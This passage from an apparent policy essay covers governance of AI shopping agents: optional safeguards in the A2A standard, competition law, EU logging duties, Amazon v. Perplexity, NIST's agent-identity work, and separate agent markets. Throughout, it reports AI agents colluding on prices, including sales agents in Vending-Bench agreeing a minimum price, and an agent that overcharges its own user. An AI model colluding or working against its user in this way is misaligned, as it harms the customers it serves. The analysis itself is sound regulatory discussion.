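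Whether such a rule works depends on how often customers complain. Suppose keeping records costs company A 5 cents per purchase, and without them one purchase in 1,000 leads to a $180 refund. The refunds would cost 18 cents per purchase on average, so keeping records is cheaper. If only one purchase in 10,000 leads to a refund, the average cost is 1.8 cents, and company A would rather pay the refunds. Customers who never learn of the cheaper chair don't complain, so the network might have to add random audits. Sellers could also avoid the rule by accepting stablecoins.

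### Why a standard may leave safeguards optional

A2A's partners include direct competitors, and the Agentic AI Foundation argues that such a broad group stays together only if no single participant controls the standard. Such a foundation can easily adopt features that all its members want, but it will find it harder to require a safeguard that costs some of them money, because nobody has to use its standard.

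When companies abandon a standard, the the share of possible connections lost is larger than the share of companies lost. Suppose 1,000 companies would adopt a minimal standard, but 200 of them would leave if it required detailed records. The number of possible pairs would fall from 499,500 to 319,600, so losing 20% of the companies would remove 36% of the possible connections. The 200 companies might then connect their agents by another method with no safeguards.

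A minimal standard also has advantages besides keeping members. An agent that asks for a weather forecast doesn't need to identify its principal or list the forecasts it rejected. Compulsory record-keeping would burden small developers and collect private information for no purpose. The maintainers might also choose the wrong safeguard while the technology is new, and every company would then have to support it for years. FIPA-ACL required a lot of its users, and few adopted it. Competition law is another reason for caution, because rivals who used a standards body to agree on how their agents should bargain might be restricting competition.

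Reid and colleagues, however, warn that core safeguards are cheaper to build now and may be impossible to add once agents operate at scale. Companies that have designed their agents to work without records will resist paying for a redesign.

A2A's maintainers could compromise by keeping the core small and publishing a stricter profile for purchases, with signed cards, a code for the principal and a minimum period for keeping messages. Marketplaces and payment networks could then require that profile by name, while developers of weather agents could ignore it. Web encryption spread in a similar way. It was optional, and many websites did without it until Let's Encrypt offered free, automatic certificates and browsers began to warn visitors about unencrypted pages. Most sites then adopted encryption, although the basic web standard still didn't require it.

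### Competition law and agreements made by software

The Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Sellers who independently match each other's prices don't break it, even if customers pay more. Using software to carry out an agreement is no defence. In 2015 a man who sold posters on Amazon agreed to plead guilty after he and his rivals used pricing algorithms to keep to prices they had fixed.

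The law is less clear when the agents make the agreement themselves. If two sales agents settled on a minimum price through messages, as the agents in Vending-Bench did, a court would have to decide whether those messages count as an agreement between their companies. If the agents only watched each other's prices, as in the pricing experiment, there might be no agreement to prove.

California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since 1 January 2026, deals with part of this problem. It covers "common pricing algorithms", which are methods or software that two or more parties use and that rely on competitors' data to influence prices or other commercial terms. The law prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an anticompetitive agreement, and it prohibits coercing another business into adopting the algorithm's recommended price. If three furniture shops use company B's sales agent,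 which draws on data from all three to set their prices, they don't break this law merely by using the same agent, since a claimant must still show an agreement or coercion.

The law also makes it easier to start a case. A claimant under California's competition statute now has to allege facts that make an agreement plausible, but not facts that tend to rule out independent action. This matters because the best evidence is usually inside the companies. Once a case survives the first attempt to dismiss it, the claimant can ask for both sides' logs, which no customer could obtain alone. Easier access to court therefore raises p, the chance of detection in the earlier condition for a profitable coalition.

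The EU's Court of Justice has already ruled on messages sent through a shared system. In *Eturas* (2016), the operator of a Lithuanian travel-booking system notified travel agencies that it would cap their online discounts at 3%. The court held that an agency that knew of the message could be presumed to have joined the arrangement unless it distanced itself. But proof that the message was sent was not enough by itself to show that an agency knew of it. Courts may have to decide whether a company "knows" about a message that only its AI agent has read. If they decide it doesn't, companies would have a reason not to read their agents' logs.

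None of these rules fits Ana's purchase well, because her agent and the shop's agent aren't competitors. Competition law can protect her from shops that jointly keep the price of an $800 chair at $900, but she would probably need consumer or contract law for help against her own agent. Company A might have misled her if it advertised that its agent finds the best price while scoring the agent on completed deals. Her case would be much weaker if the company promised only to find a suitable chair within her budget.

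### Logging duties in the EU

The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically while they run. The companies that supply or use these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, which would have been long enough for Ana's complaint. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices.

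Shopping agents aren't on the list, but agents that filter job applicants or assess a person's creditworthiness generally are. The duty would cover much of the hiring example that Google used to introduce A2A, but not the example of Ana's chair. It also applies to each system separately and doesn't require two companies to make their logs match. To find coalitions, a regulator would need a further rule on what to record about offers and how to link the two companies' logs.

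### Amazon v. Perplexity

The dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity is partly about whether a website can require agents to identify themselves. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. According to National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website*, Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release to keep its AI products out of the store. Perplexity chose not to use a label (a user-agent string) that would have let Amazon detect and block the assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under a federal computer-hacking law and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district judge temporarily barred the assistant from the site.

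The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban on 4 August 2026. Comet's assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions, but only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The court therefore concluded that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon, with the assistant as a tool. It was also concerned that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to criminal liability for shopping with an assistant. Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports that Amazon asked the full court to reconsider. On 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

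Under the ruling, a marketplace can still require agents to identify themselves, because the court left Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service. The marketplace would have to enforce that rule as a contract or by technical means, rather than rely on computer-access laws. According to National Law Review, the court applied two of those laws to one technical design, and the result could differ if a provider's own servers contacted the shop.

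The case continues in the district court. At a hearing in November, the judge indicated that a claim about Perplexity's own employees might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). On 1 December, the judge narrowed Amazon's amended lawsuit but let its claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

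An identification rule can also serve a marketplace's commercial interests. Amazon's lawsuit cites security risks, but The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* reports Perplexity's claim that Amazon objects to agents because they don't look at its advertising. Both motives are plausible. A marketplace that can recognise every outside agent can exclude dangerous agents, but also those that compare prices elsewhere. A regulator could let marketplaces demand identification on condition that they admit every agent that meets published safety requirements.

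### NIST's work on agent identity

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. The initiative supports industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research into agent security and identity. It complements the FIDO Alliance's work on agent payments.

NIST's cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on agent identity the same month, asking how organisations should identify agents, limit their authority, and link their actions to the people who authorised them. The centre listed MCP and OAuth among the standards a demonstration project might use. The proposed examples were agents that organisations run for their own office work, security and software development, so the project would begin in the singular tier. Its results could help company A control its agent but wouldn't settle how a shop should recognise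 that agent.

NIST's guidance is voluntary for private companies. Government buyers could give it more force by refusing to buy agents that don't follow it. Suppliers would then have a reason to build the safeguards, and might find it cheaper to include them in the version they sell to everyone else.

### Separate markets for agents

Most of these measures add rules to markets that people already use. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev et al., 2025) considers building markets specifically for agents. It classifies such markets by whether people designed them or they emerged spontaneously, and by how easily money and effects pass between them and the human economy. The paper expects current trends to produce a large agent economy that nobody designed, with few barriers between it and the human one. It argues for designing the market instead, so that people can steer it and contain its failures.

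One of their proposals is to give each person's agent the same amount of a virtual currency to bid for scarce resources. Suppose every shopper's agent receives 100 tokens a month to bid for delivery times, and nobody may exchange tokens for dollars. If two agents form a coalition that makes Ana overpay for a Thursday morning delivery, or a fault suddenly multiplies the price of every delivery, she can lose tokens but no money.

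But the chair costs dollars, so the purchase that harmed Ana would still take place in the human economy. A barrier strong enough to prevent her $180 loss would also stop her agent from buying the chair. People may also find ways around a barrier. For example, a shopper with spare tokens could bid for a delivery time on behalf of a richer neighbour in return for $5.

Equal budgets also don't guarantee equal results. Reid and colleagues cite experiments in which more capable agents negotiated significantly better deals, so a shopper with a better agent would get more from the same 100 tokens. Separation doesn't stop collusion inside the market either, since two agents could take turns bidding low for the best delivery times. Somebody also has to run the market and persuade companies to join, even though they could deal with each other freely outside it.

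A separate market may be more useful as a place to test agents. Reid and colleagues recommend shared test environments where agents from different companies interact before they are put to real use. A marketplace could give company A's agent play money in such an environment, offer it both chairs in hundreds of trial purchases, and let it spend real dollars only if it regularly found the cheaper one.
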